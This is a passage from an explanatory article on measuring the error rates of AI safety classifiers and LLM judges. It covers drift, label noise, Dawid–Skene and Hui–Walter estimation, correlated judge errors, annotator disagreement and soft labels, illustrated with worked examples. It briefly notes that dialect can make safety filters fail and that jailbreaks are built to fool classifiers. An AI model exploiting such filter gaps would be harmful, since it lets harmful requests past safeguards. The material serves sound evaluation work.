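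Newer systems show related problems. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites a finding that reward models, which score responses during a language model's training, were about 4% less accurate on average on texts in African American Language. *Not Safe for All* (2026) reports that dialect can make image generators' safety filters fail, much as less common languages can make chatbots' safeguards fail. Those failures let harmful requests through, so speakers of a dialect may face more misses in one system and more false alarms in another. Finding out which errors a system makes more often for a group requires measuring each group's error rates separately.

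### When the classifier, policy or traffic changes

Error rates measured in January may be wrong by June. A frozen reference set, which keeps the items, human labels, prompt and settings fixed, helps to identify the cause. Rerunning the classifier on it reveals changes in the classifier, but not in the messages users send.

| What changed | Result of rerunning the frozen set | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
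| Classifier | Verdicts change | Use the new error rates |
| Policy | Old labels no longer apply | Relabel the affected items |
| Traffic | No change | Label new items |

Replacing a classifier is the easiest case because the human labels remain valid. Fiedler points out that neither Rogan–Gladen nor PPI++ needs new labels for a new judge if the team runs that judge on the existing labelled set. In this made-up example, the set contains 200 harmful and 800 harmless conversations.

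| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations caught | 180 (90%) | 184 (92%) |
| False alarms | 40 (5%) | 72 (9%) |
| Flag rate if 2% of traffic is harmful | 6.7% | 10.7% |
| Corrected rate | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Correcting each version's flag rate with that version's own error rates removes the apparent rise of nearly 60% in harmful conversations.

Because both versions label the same items, an analyst can compare them item by item. Suppose that on 800 harmless conversations, the new version adds 40 false alarms and removes eight old ones. The false-alarm rate then rises by 4 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about ±1.7 points. If each version were tested on a separate sample of 800 harmless conversations, the margin would be ±2.5 points.

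Regular reruns also catch unannounced drift. Saving the old verdicts matters too, because providers sometimes withdraw models, as happened with one of the 12 judges in Sunkavalli's essay audit.

A revised policy changes what counts as a correct verdict. If a new rule prohibits something that the old one allowed, a classifier that follows the new rule will appear to raise false alarms when scored against the old labels. The team can relabel the items that the new rule might affect and keep both sets of labels. It can then measure one month's traffic under both policies to see how much of a change in the published rate comes from the new definition.

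Changed traffic is harder to deal with because the frozen set contains only old items. New slang, a new group of users or a new product feature could change the classifier's error rates without affecting its verdicts on the frozen set. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that unlabelled data can't solve this without further assumptions. Two populations can have identical texts and scores but different true labels, so no method that uses only texts and scores can tell them apart.

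They also tested how well corrections to a judge's stated probabilities transferred between eight kinds of task, such as mathematics, coding and summarising. Corrections fitted on one task and applied to another did harm in 34% of cases. Fitting a simpler correction to 16 labelled items from the new task reduced this to 9%. The two corrections used different formulas, so the new labels may not explain all of the improvement. Most of the judges were small models, and the reference labels came from automatic rules, so the figures may not apply to safety judges.

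Sixteen labels can be enough to adjust one number in a formula, but they are too few to measure error rates. A team that publishes a monthly rate needs a larger random sample of new items, or several small ones that it can combine while the traffic is stable.

### Running two versions side by side

A frozen set shows how two versions differ on old items. To compare them on current items, a team can run both on the same live traffic for a few weeks before retiring the old version. The overlap also lets the team connect the old series of flag rates to the new one.

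The ratio between the two flag rates is a poor way to connect them. In the example above, the new version flags 1.59 times as many conversations when 2% are harmful. If the true rate were 4%, the old version would flag 8.4%, and multiplying by 1.59 would give 13.4%. The new version would actually flag 12.3%. The correct conversion uses the error rates of both versions:

new flag rate = new false-alarm rate + (new *J* / old *J*) × (old flag rate − old false-alarm rate).

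The two versions have nearly equal J (0.85 and 0.83), so the conversion amounts to adding about 4 percentage points. If J had changed substantially, adding a fixed amount would not work either.

Of the conversations in the overlap period, people should first label those on which the versions disagree, along with a random sample of the rest, as in the two-test design that the FDA describes.

How often the versions disagree can reveal gaps in the frozen set even before anyone labels the new items. Suppose they disagree on 5% of the frozen set, weighted to match the live flag rates, but on 12% of live traffic. The frozen set then probably lacks some kinds of conversation that are now common, and the team needs to check the set's error rates against fresh labels before using them to correct the new version's counts.

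## What happens when the human labels are wrong?

A classifier that makes no mistakes can still score badly if the people who labelled the reference set made some. A poor classifier can also look excellent if it makes the same mistakes as the annotators. Label noise is the usual term for mistakes that the annotators themselves would accept as mistakes. Most of the corrections described so far ignore it. For example, Shen and colleagues treat human labels as expensive but reliable.

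### A perfect classifier

Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are unsafe and a classifier gets every response right. The annotators have 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, so they miss five unsafe responses and label 45 safe ones unsafe.

| | Annotators: unsafe | Annotators: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: unsafe | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Classifier: safe | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

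An analyst who trusts the annotators will calculate a sensitivity of 95 / 140, or 67.9%, and a specificity of 855 / 860, or 99.4%. The labelling errors reduce sensitivity far more because there are nine safe responses for every unsafe one, so even a 5% error rate labels many safe responses as unsafe. This effect grows as the behaviour becomes rarer.

| True share of unsafe responses | Apparent sensitivity of a perfect classifier |
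|---|---|
| 50% | 95.0% |
| 10% | 67.9% |
| 1% | 16.1% |
| 0.07% | 1.3% |

Labelling mistakes also carry over into corrected rates. This classifier flags 10% of responses, which is the true unsafe rate. The Rogan–Gladen formula, using the apparent error rates, changes that to 14%, the share that the annotators called unsafe, and PPI gives the same result.

When the comparison labels fall short of a reference standard, FDA recommends calling the results "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity. The calculations are the same, but the new names make it harder to mistake 67.9% for a property of the classifier alone.

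An analyst who knows the annotators' error rates can correct for them. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* lists seven methods for this. One simple approach is to apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to the annotators' labels, separately for flagged and unflagged responses. The annotators called 95% of the flagged responses unsafe, which corrects to (0.95 − 0.05) / 0.90, or 100%. They called 5% of the unflagged responses unsafe, which corrects to zero. The correction recovers the classifier's perfect record, provided that the annotators' error rates don't depend on whether the classifier was right.

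Researchers can estimate an annotator's error rates by mixing in control items whose true labels they already know. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) did this while auditing image benchmarks. The annotator never rejected a correct label among the control items but accepted 29% of the wrong ones. Correcting for these missed errors raised the estimated share of wrong labels in one benchmark, ImageNet-Hard, from about 36% to 44%.

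Random label errors do less harm to comparisons between classifiers than to individual scores. If a share ε of yes-or-no labels is flipped at random, a classifier's apparent accuracy is ε + (1 − 2ε) × its true accuracy. With 5% of labels flipped, classifiers with true accuracies of 90% and 80% would score 86% and 77% on average, so the better one stays ahead. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) derives the same factor, 1 − 2ε, for a gap between two measures on a safety benchmark. It adds that label errors related to the model's score could widen the gap.

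### A classifier that has learned the annotators' mistakes

Now suppose a second classifier gives all 1,000 responses the same labels as the annotators, including the 50 wrong ones.

| | Perfect classifier | Copy of the annotators |
|---|---|---|
| True sensitivity | 100% | 95% |
| True precision | 100% | 67.9% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 67.9% | 100% |
| Apparent precision | 95% | 100% |

A developer choosing between the two classifiers on this reference set would pick the wrong one. Real classifiers reproduce only some of the annotators' mistakes, but even that makes scores hard to interpret. A classifier whose true sensitivity and specificity are both 95% would have an apparent sensitivity of about 66% if its errors were unrelated to the annotators', and 100% if it made exactly the same errors.

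A classifier is most likely to copy labelling mistakes when they follow a pattern it can learn, such as annotators treating a dialect as abusive. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports an example from outside safety, in a collection of 400,000 labelled documents. The collection's creators had never specified the boundaries between some categories, so the same errors recurred in the training, validation and test data. A model trained on these labels learned the wrong convention and applied it with high confidence. Testing on held-out data doesn't reveal such errors, because the test labels contain the same mistakes.

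### How often are reference labels wrong?

In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 3.4% of labels were wrong, on average, in the test sets of ten popular datasets, including ImageNet and Amazon Reviews. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) reports that correcting these errors changed the ranking of models. Northcutt and colleagues found possible errors with confident learning, which flags items where a model trained on other data confidently predicts a different label. The method works when errors are rare, but it failed on RVL-CDIP, where the model was confident in the wrong labels.

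In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found and fixed an average of 6.16% label errors in 11 datasets for training harmless language models. The datasets were built from sources including Civil Comments, BeaverTails and SafeRLHF.

Other audits have relied more on people. *Digital Guardians* (2025) had four annotators relabel a sample of comments from German newspaper sites, and *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) re-examined a hate-speech dataset under new guidelines. Three studies reviewed cases where a classifier disagreed with the label: *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), which used the HateXplain dataset, and *CourtGuard* (2026) and *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which both introduce safety classifiers. *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark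 of AI agents' action records, had every item reviewed by people.

| Audit | Labels reviewed | Labels disputed |
|---|---|---|
| *Digital Guardians* | 91 sampled comments | 5 (5.5%), by all four annotators |
| *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors* | Hate-speech posts, under new guidelines | 48.7% |
| *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales* | 597 disagreements among 1,922 test items | 335 (17.4% of all items) |
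| *CourtGuard*, ToxicChat sample | "Safe" items that its model flagged | 14.4% of all 270 items |
| *HaloGuard 1.0* | 1,420 disagreements | 731 (51.5% of those reviewed) |
| *ATBench* | Every item | 5 safe-or-unsafe verdicts |

These figures depend on how the auditors decided that a label was wrong. In *Digital Guardians*, each annotator changed between 16 and 26 of the 91 labels, so an audit by just one of them would have put the error rate between 18% and 29%. All four agreed that a label was wrong in only five cases. From those five, the researchers estimated with 90% confidence that 78 to 96 of the 1,592 test items were mislabelled, but that range is too narrow for such a small sample. A Wilson interval at the same confidence level gives about 43 to 173.

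The 48.7% figure is the least convincing measure of label noise because much of the disagreement may not come from mistakes. The researchers suggest that the original standards were unclear and the boundaries between the three categories were fuzzy, so many of the original annotators might defend their labels.

The five verdicts changed in *ATBench* may understate the number of errors, since the reviewers were checking existing labels, not labelling from scratch. The reviewers also made 165 corrections to finer labels, such as the source of the risk or how the agent failed. A team that uses a dataset only for safe-or-unsafe verdicts can tolerate errors in these finer labels that would matter a lot for a breakdown by type of harm.

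In the HaloGuard review, nearly all the labels that reviewers rejected had marked a prompt as harmful. Reviewers judged the benchmark wrong in 77% of the guard's apparent misses but only 3% of its apparent false alarms. The benchmarks had labelled prompts such as "Tell me a joke about men" and "Write a plan for world domination" as harmful. Relabelling lowered the miss rate of the guard's smaller version from 9.5% to 3.1%. Many of the relabelled prompts do look harmless, but the guard's developers reviewed the labels against their own policy, so some of the improvement may come from replacing the benchmark's definition of harm with the one they had trained the guard to follow.

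### Rechecking only the disagreements

Like discrepant analysis, reviews of this kind miss every mistake that the classifier shares with the annotators. In the example above, reviewing the perfect classifier's disagreements would find all 50 responses that the annotators mislabelled, while reviewing the copy's disagreements would find none of them.

The same problem affects HaloGuard's revised figures. If benchmark annotators label too many prompts harmful, the guard has probably flagged some of the same harmless prompts. These false alarms count as correct because the guard's output matches the label, and nobody reviewed them. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes its revised error rates as conservative because reviewers did not check every disagreement and left ambiguous cases as failures. But the unreviewed agreements could mean the revised rates are too low, particularly the false-alarm rate, which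 fell from 4.3% to 3.2%.

The review can favour the model that selects the items, as with He and colleagues' model-triggered recheck. The CourtGuard team looked for responses labelled "safe" that its model had flagged, and changed a label only if three people all agreed with the model's reasoning. On ToxicChat, CourtGuard's accuracy rose from 72% to 86%. This 14-point rise almost exactly matches the share of labels changed, because every change turned one of CourtGuard's errors into a correct answer. WildGuard's accuracy rose from 66% to 77%, and CourtGuard's lead in F1 grew from 5 points to 12.

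The label changes may well be right, because WildGuard's accuracy could have risen by 11 points only if it had also flagged most of the relabelled responses. But nobody searched for label errors whose correction would have helped WildGuard, such as unsafe responses labelled "safe" that it caught and CourtGuard missed. The auditors also read CourtGuard's reasoning before deciding, which could have swayed them.

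Other fields offer more cautious examples. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), an audit of two logic datasets, hid the tested models' outputs from the annotators who corrected the labels. *Self-Driving Datasets* (2026) reviewed only disagreements with biomedical databases and reported the resulting error rates as lower bounds. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a third laboratory test agreed with the new test in 55 of 86 disagreements and with the older one in 31. The researchers published these counts but did not reclassify any results, because the third test could also be wrong.

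The FDA holds that retesting only the cases where two methods disagree can show which method is right more often, but not by how much, even when the retest uses a true reference standard.

### Finding the truth from votes alone

Sometimes no label is trustworthy enough to serve as the reference. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate each annotator's error rates and the true labels together, using only the annotators' votes. The method works in rounds:

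1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at each item's true label.
2. Compare each annotator with those guesses to get an error table, which contains the annotator's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use the error tables and the estimated prevalence to calculate the probability that each item is unsafe.
4. Recalculate the error tables and the prevalence from those probabilities. An item with a 75% chance of being unsafe counts as three quarters of an unsafe item and one quarter of a safe one.
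5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. The odds that an item is unsafe are

prior odds × the product, over all annotators, of *P*(vote | unsafe) / *P*(vote | safe).

Suppose three annotators, A, B and C, label 100 responses. The table covers the 50 that the majority calls unsafe. The other 50 follow the same pattern with "safe" and "unsafe" swapped.

| Votes of A, B and C | Responses | Chance of being unsafe, first round | Chance of being unsafe, final |
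|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, unsafe, unsafe | 29 | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Unsafe, unsafe, safe | 8 | 90% | 90% |
| Unsafe, safe, unsafe | 8 | 90% | 90% |
| Safe, unsafe, unsafe | 5 | 75% | 64% |

A agrees with the majority on 45 of these 50 responses (90%), and B and C each agree on 42 (84%). Because of the mirror image, each annotator's sensitivity equals their specificity, and the prior odds are even. In the last row, where B and C outvote A, the odds that B and C are right are (0.10 / 0.90) × (0.84 / 0.16)², or about 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%.

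Those probabilities then give new error tables.

| | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B and of C |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 90.0% | 84.0% |
| After one update | 89.0% | 81.3% |
| After two updates | 89.1% | 80.6% |
| Final | 90.0% | 80.0% |

The votes in this example match what three annotators with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 80% would produce on average, so the method has recovered the correct accuracies without any trusted labels. The majority vote overstated the accuracy of B and C because it counted them as correct whenever they were both wrong and outvoted A.

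The equations have a second solution, in which "safe" and "unsafe" are swapped and every annotator is usually wrong. Analysts normally choose the solution in which the annotators do better than chance.

### Two classifiers and two populations

With only two sets of verdicts, there is no majority to start from. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two medical tests are enough if researchers give both to two populations with different rates of disease. *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (2022) applies their approach to classifiers. The populations could be ordinary chatbot traffic and a collection of attempted jailbreaks.

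The six unknowns are a sensitivity and a specificity for each of the two classifiers, and the true rate in each of the two populations. In one population, the analyst can count how often both classifiers flag an item, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. These four shares must add to 100%, so only three are independent. Two populations therefore give six independent quantities for six unknowns. A single population would give three for five unknowns, which is too few.

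Each quantity gives one equation. If *x* is the true rate in a population, the share of items that both classifiers flag is

*x* × *Se*₁ × *Se*₂ + (1 − *x*) × (1 − *Sp*₁) × (1 − *Sp*₂).

The two populations must have different true rates, or the second adds no new information. The classifiers' error rates must be the same in both, which is the invariance assumption again. This assumption is doubtful if the populations are ordinary traffic and jailbreaks, since jailbreaks are designed to fool classifiers.

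Results can be poor even on a simple task. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) tried the method on two classifiers of breast tumours. The method estimated the rate as 81.9% in one population, where the true rate was 63.5%, and as 3.5% in the other, where it was 12.2%. The researchers had divided the cases into populations by the tumours' features, so the error rates may have differed between populations. They had also trained both classifiers on the same data, so the two may have made the same mistakes.

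### When the judges share mistakes

Both methods assume conditional independence. Among truly safe responses, one judge's mistake must not make another's more likely, and the same must hold among truly unsafe ones. This assumption lets the equations multiply the judges' error rates together.

Now suppose the assumption fails because B and C are two versions of one language model and always give the same verdict. Each is still 80% accurate, and A is still 90% accurate.

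| Votes of A, B and C | Responses | Truly unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, unsafe, unsafe | 37 | 36 |
| Safe, unsafe, unsafe | 13 | 4 |
| Unsafe, safe, safe | 13 | 9 |
| Safe, safe, safe | 37 | 1 |

B and C form the majority every time, so Dawid–Skene estimates that both are 100% accurate and that A, the best judge, is only 74% accurate. The algorithm stops there because another round would not change the estimates. Hui–Walter fails in the same way. Two identical classifiers with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% would appear perfect, and a population in which 10% of items are positive would appear to have 18% positives.

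The votes show no sign of the problem because the wrong answer fits them perfectly. Three judges can produce eight patterns of votes, whose frequencies give seven independent quantities. The method needs all seven to estimate its seven unknowns (three sensitivities, three specificities and the prevalence), which leaves none to test the assumption. The FDA warns that different models of this kind can fit the data equally well yet give very different sensitivities and specificities.

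Language models are likely to share mistakes, as the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* did. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) cites as reasons shared training text, synthetic data, alignment procedures and distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. It argues that the models' errors can depend on one another in any way, in which case the votes can only narrow the answer to a range.

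*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies Dawid–Skene to the yes-or-no verdicts of language-model judges and uses the resulting probabilities to measure how uncertain each verdict is. It compares this with a simpler measure of how evenly the votes are split, which equals one minus the concordance score described earlier. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judges with correlated errors was equivalent to about two independent judges. A common formula for the effective number of votes among *n* judges is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For nine judges, this gives two effective votes when ρ is about 0.44. The study used a language-understanding benchmark, so the number may differ for safety judges.

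Models from different companies may still make the same mistakes. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items from six safety benchmarks without seeing the existing labels. The models' kappas with those labels were 0.89 and 0.87, and their kappa with each other was 0.92. If the set was balanced, these figures imply that one model disagreed with about eight labels and the other with about ten, with about six in common. If every label were right and the models' errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one in common. Either several of the labels are wrong or the models share mistakes. Dawid–Skene would tend to treat the labels as wrong, because two models disagree with each of them.

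Some methods try to model the dependence. *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (2025) compares two that allow for related errors among three or more medical tests. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models related errors among language models used as judges. Such methods have more unknowns, so they need more judges or further assumptions. The FDA recommends reporting results from several models with different assumptions.

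A modest number of trusted labels can help more than a better model. In the example with identical judges, A disagrees with B and C on 26 responses. An expert who labelled those 26 correctly would side with A on 18 of them, enough to show that Dawid–Skene had ranked the judges wrongly. To estimate each judge's accuracy, the expert would also have to label a sample of the 74 responses on which all three agree, because two of those verdicts are wrong.

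## What should count as correct when careful annotators disagree?

Expert labels can settle which judge is right only if other experts would have given the same labels. The psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed with each other 71–77% of the time, and more training might not have removed the disagreement. Disagreement that remains after competent people have read the policy and labelled carefully is called human label variation. It affects every measure of a classifier, because sensitivity and precision both depend on which items people label positive.

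### Slips, unclear rules and different values

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, separate three sources of disagreement, each with its own remedy.

| Source | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slips in applying the rules | The instructions ask whether the chatbot's reply is safe, but an annotator marks a refusal unsafe because the user's request was harmful | Better training and quality checks |
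| Ambiguity in the policy | A ban on "offensive language" doesn't say whether it covers quoting such language in a lesson | A clearer policy |
| Differences in values | A user insists that the Earth is flat, and annotators disagree on whether a chatbot may kindly change the subject | Deliberation about how to include different views |

A majority vote treats disagreement the same way whether it comes from a slip, an unclear rule or a difference in values. It removes slips well if most annotators understood the task, but it also hides unclear rules and overrides the minority's values.

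Ambiguity is often hard to separate from differences in values, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge. Somebody has to decide whether lessons may quote slurs, and that decision favours some people's values over others'. Once the rule is clear, annotators who dislike it can still apply it. Their labels will then match, but this only shows that they understand the rule.

### Inferring an annotator's rules

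Asking annotators to explain every label is expensive, and people often misreport their own reasons. Oesterling and colleagues instead inferred each annotator's rules from the labels alone:

1. Compile a list of concepts that might matter, such as a mention of a weapon or a chatbot changing the subject.
2. Have software mark which concepts appear in each text, without deciding whether they are harmful.
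3. For each annotator, fit a short list of rules that predicts the labels. Each rule is a combination of concepts, and a text counts as unsafe if any rule applies.
4. Compare two annotators' lists and examine the rules that appear in only one.

They first tested the method on language models, because they could control what the models treated as unsafe. They told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the inferred rules reflected the difference. They also tested five models without such instructions on exchanges about drugs and weapons from the BeaverTails dataset. Pairs of these models disagreed on 10–20% of the items. The inferred rules predicted 71–83% of each model's labels but identified only 47–78% of the responses it labelled unsafe, so they left much of each model's behaviour unexplained.

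The human labels came from DICES-350, a set of 350 conversations between people and chatbots. Each conversation has safety labels from 123 people, whose age, gender, education and ethnicity are recorded, plus a label from safety experts. Oesterling and colleagues compared each annotator's rules with rules fitted to the expert labels and found three common patterns.

- Some annotators marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot replied safely. Oesterling and colleagues count this as a slip, since the task was to judge the reply.
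- Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user. The experts labelled these replies safe, but the policy did not say whether a deflection was good enough.
- Others objected to follow-up questions about harmful topics, which can encourage the user to continue. The policy did not cover this case either.

Labels differed by age and education. Millennials were more likely than older annotators to call the change of subject in the flat-Earth conversation unsafe. College-educated annotators labelled a reply about drinking tea for a cough unsafe, perhaps because it resembled medical advice, while those with a high-school education or less labelled it safe.

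To check that such rules were meaningful, the researchers counted the disagreements between two groups that were explained only by rules unique to one of them. If the count includes the conversations used to fit the rules, some of the match comes from the fitting itself, so new conversations would be a better test.

The method shows which conversations an annotator treats differently, but not why. An annotator who flags every conversation with a racist user may have misread the instructions, or may believe that any friendly reply to a racist is unsafe. To find out, a developer could repeat the instructions and ask for new labels. The disagreement should disappear if the annotator had misread the instructions, but may remain if the annotator has a considered objection to them.

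### The best attainable score

Disagreement between people limits how well any classifier can score against their labels. Suppose two clinicians each give a yes-or-no verdict, there is one true answer, and each clinician is right with probability *a*, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)².

Solving for *a* gives

*a* = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2.

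When two clinicians agree 74% of the time, the middle of the range for OpenAI's clinicians, *a* is about 85%. Even a perfect classifier would then match a single clinician only 85% of the time. It would match the majority of three clinicians 94% of the time, and the majority of five 97%, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out.

The calculation fails if there is no single truth. Suppose instead that the clinicians belong to two equally large schools of thought and never make slips. Members of the same school always agree, and the two schools disagree on 52% of responses. Two clinicians chosen at random will again agree 74% of the time.

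| | One truth, independent slips | Two schools, no slips |
|---|---|---|
| Two clinicians agree | 74% | 74% |
| One clinician, asked twice, gives the same answer | 74% | 100% |
| Best average match with one clinician | 85% | 74% |
| Effect of a larger panel | The majority approaches the truth | The panel stays split on 52% of responses |

A classifier that always matched one school of annotators would match the other only 48% of the time, so no classifier could average more than 74% across both. Perfect accuracy is undefined until someone chooses which school's labels to treat as correct.

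Real disagreements lie between these cases. If a share *p* of clinicians gives the more common answer to an item, the best single verdict matches a random clinician with probability *p*. For any mixture of easy and contested items with an average agreement of 74%, the best average match is between 74% and 85%. The single-truth calculation gives the top of this range, so a developer who relies on it may mistake unavoidable disagreement for classifier error.

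### Asking the same person twice

The second row of the table suggests a way to tell slips from settled opinions, which Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) developed into a method in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*. They define an annotator's primary label as the one that person would give most often if asked about the same item many times. Many datasets repeat some questions to check attention, and the repeats show how often a label differs from the primary one. For datasets without repeats, the researchers estimate this rate from patterns in the dataset's table of items and labels.

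A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose annotators repeat their own yes-or-no verdict 90% of the time and slips are random. Each verdict then has about a 5% chance of being a slip, and two people with the same opinion would agree 90% of the time. If they actually agree 74% of the time, the share of cases *s* in which their settled opinions match satisfies

0.90 × *s* + 0.10 × (1 − *s*) = 0.74,

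so *s* is 80%. On the other 20% of items, the two people really do hold different opinions.

After removing the estimated slips, Gordon and colleagues scored classifiers against each person's primary label instead of one combined label. On a popular test for toxic comments, models had reportedly reached an AUROC of 0.95. A hypothetical classifier that reproduced every combined label would reach only 0.73 against individual primary labels. This way of scoring made little difference on classic tasks such as recognising objects in photographs, where people mostly agree.

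Gordon and colleagues suggest calculating this ceiling from a small sample before labelling a full dataset. If the ceiling is low, a team can rewrite the task or plan for contested cases. But the method can't detect a consistent misunderstanding. The DICES annotators who judged the user instead of the chatbot would probably have done the same if they had labelled the conversations again, and the method would have treated their error as a settled opinion.

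### Majority votes and expert rulings

Most reference sets still have one label per item, which comes from a vote or from a senior reviewer. This works well when the developer has already fixed the policy, because the annotators' task is then to apply the rules, whatever they think of them. A single label also gives users a consistent standard and the developer a clear test.

The main objection to majority voting is that it can overrule the people a policy is supposed to protect. Suppose 13% of annotators belong to a group that a message insults. If 90% of that group call the message unsafe, but only 30% of other annotators do, then 38% of all annotators call it unsafe and it is labelled safe. About two thirds of randomly chosen three-person panels would include nobody from the group.

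A high overall agreement rate can conceal how contested the positive labels are. Gordon and colleagues cite a study of about 24,000 tweets with a reported agreement of 92%. In that study, 5% of the tweets were labelled hate speech by a majority of annotators, but only 1.3% unanimously. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found some disagreement on 85% of the comments in its dataset. Even when everyone agreed that a comment was toxic, they disagreed on the type of toxicity, such as threat or insult.

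Relying on expert rulings avoids counting votes, but experts disagree too. In another study that Gordon and colleagues cite, moderators of a popular Reddit forum disagreed on 29% of removed posts. Better definitions may not help much either, since one study found that giving annotators a definition of hate speech barely improved their agreement.

Experts can reasonably settle what a policy means if they wrote it or have the authority to interpret it. Their rulings are weaker evidence of what the public finds harmful. If a developer uses expert labels to claim that 2% of replies are "harmful", the 2% is the share of replies that break the developer's rules.

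### Keeping the full distribution

A developer can keep the share of annotators who gave each answer, known as a soft label, instead of choosing one label. Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Bielik Guard* for a family of Polish-language safety classifiers. More than 1,500 volunteers rated 6,885 texts, with an average of seven or eight ratings per text. The classifiers learned to predict the percentage of people who would put a text in each of five categories, such as hate or self-harm. A text that 66% of people call hateful therefore has a different training target from one that everybody calls hateful.

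Wróbel and colleagues deliberately report no agreement statistics because, they argue, such measures assume a single correct label and the percentages already show how much people agree on each text. But agreement statistics can be useful without that assumption. For example, a very low Krippendorff's alpha could be a sign of careless volunteers. A 50% label could mean that the public is split or that half the volunteers misread the text. The team looked for inconsistent labels and had experts check controversial texts, which reduces this risk. Having the same people rate the texts again would measure it.

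Soft labels also don't remove the need for a decision. Gordon and colleagues point out that a platform must either remove a comment or leave it up, and that a model that predicts perfectly how annotators split can still make decisions that many people dislike. Wróbel and colleagues needed yes-or-no labels to calculate measures such as precision, so they counted a text as belonging to a category if at least 60% of its annotators said it did.

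With so few ratings per text, that cut-off is unstable. Suppose exactly 60% of all possible annotators would call a text hateful. With seven ratings, the text needs at least five "hateful" ratings to meet the cut-off, and it gets them 42% of the time. With eight ratings, it still needs only five, and it gets them 59% of the time. The reference label for such a text therefore depends largely on who rated it and how many people did. This instability may contribute to the classifiers' lower F1 scores on hate (0.63 and 0.67) than on sexual content (0.89 and 0.92).

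The evaluation also applied a lower cut-off, 50%, to the classifiers' predictions than to the human labels. A classifier that perfectly predicted the percentage of people who called each text hateful would therefore flag a text that four of seven people (57%) called hateful, and the evaluation would count this as a false alarm.

The choice of cut-off can greatly change the results of a calibration. In this made-up example, a classifier labels 1,000 responses that a large panel has also rated.

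| Share of panel calling the response unsafe | Responses | Flagged by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 850 | 0 |
| 30% | 60 | 20 |
| 55% | 50 | 40 |
| All | 40 | 40 |

The classifier flags 10% of the responses. Its error rates depend on how many annotators must object before a response counts as unsafe, and so does the unsafe rate estimated after correcting for those errors.

| Cut-off | Unsafe rate | Sensitivity | Precision |
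|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15% | 67% | 100% |
| 50% | 9% | 89% | 80% |
| 60% | 4% | 100% | 40% |

Defenders of soft labels can reply that every filter has such a cut-off, and that a majority vote merely fixes it at 50% before anyone has considered the consequences. Wróbel and colleagues leave the choice to whoever uses the classifier. One way to choose is to weigh the two kinds of complaint. If leaving a text up wrongs everyone who finds it hateful, and removing it wrongs everyone who finds it harmless, the total wrong is smallest with a cut-off of

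weight of a wrongful removal / (weight of a wrongful removal + weight of wrongly leaving it up).

A cut-off of 60% makes wrongly removing a text count 1.5 times as much as wrongly leaving one up. If leaving up a text that encourages self-harm seemed three times as bad as removing a harmless one, the cut-off would be 25%. A team that only wants to measure a rate doesn't have to choose a cut-off, because it can publish results at several.

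A percentage also depends on whom the developer asked. Wróbel and colleagues recruited volunteers through webinars, social media and the community around a Polish language model, so 66% is the share of those volunteers, not of Polish speakers in general.

### Choosing whose view counts

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes that choice explicit. Its system learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a new comment. The developer then specifies a jury, for example six men and six women divided evenly among four ethnic groups. The system repeatedly draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their labels and combines them.

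In the earlier example, 38% of all annotators called the insulting message unsafe. If half of a jury's seats were reserved for the insulted group, an average of 60% of jurors would call it unsafe, and the verdict would change. The developer can also vary the jury with the topic, for instance by adding religious jurors when a comment is about religion.

Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries for judging toxic comments. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members, and 31.5 times as many non-binary members, as the juries implied by a large existing dataset. Using the moderators' juries changed the classification of 14% of comments. The system that predicted individual jurors' ratings had an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined labels.

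These results show that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the moderators chose well. A developer could pack a jury to get a preferred verdict. The system offers some protection by finding the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a decision. In the example, the verdict on the insulting message would change back if the group had fewer than a third of the seats. The broader objection also applies to majority voting, where the jury is whoever happened to take the annotation job and nobody has to defend that choice.

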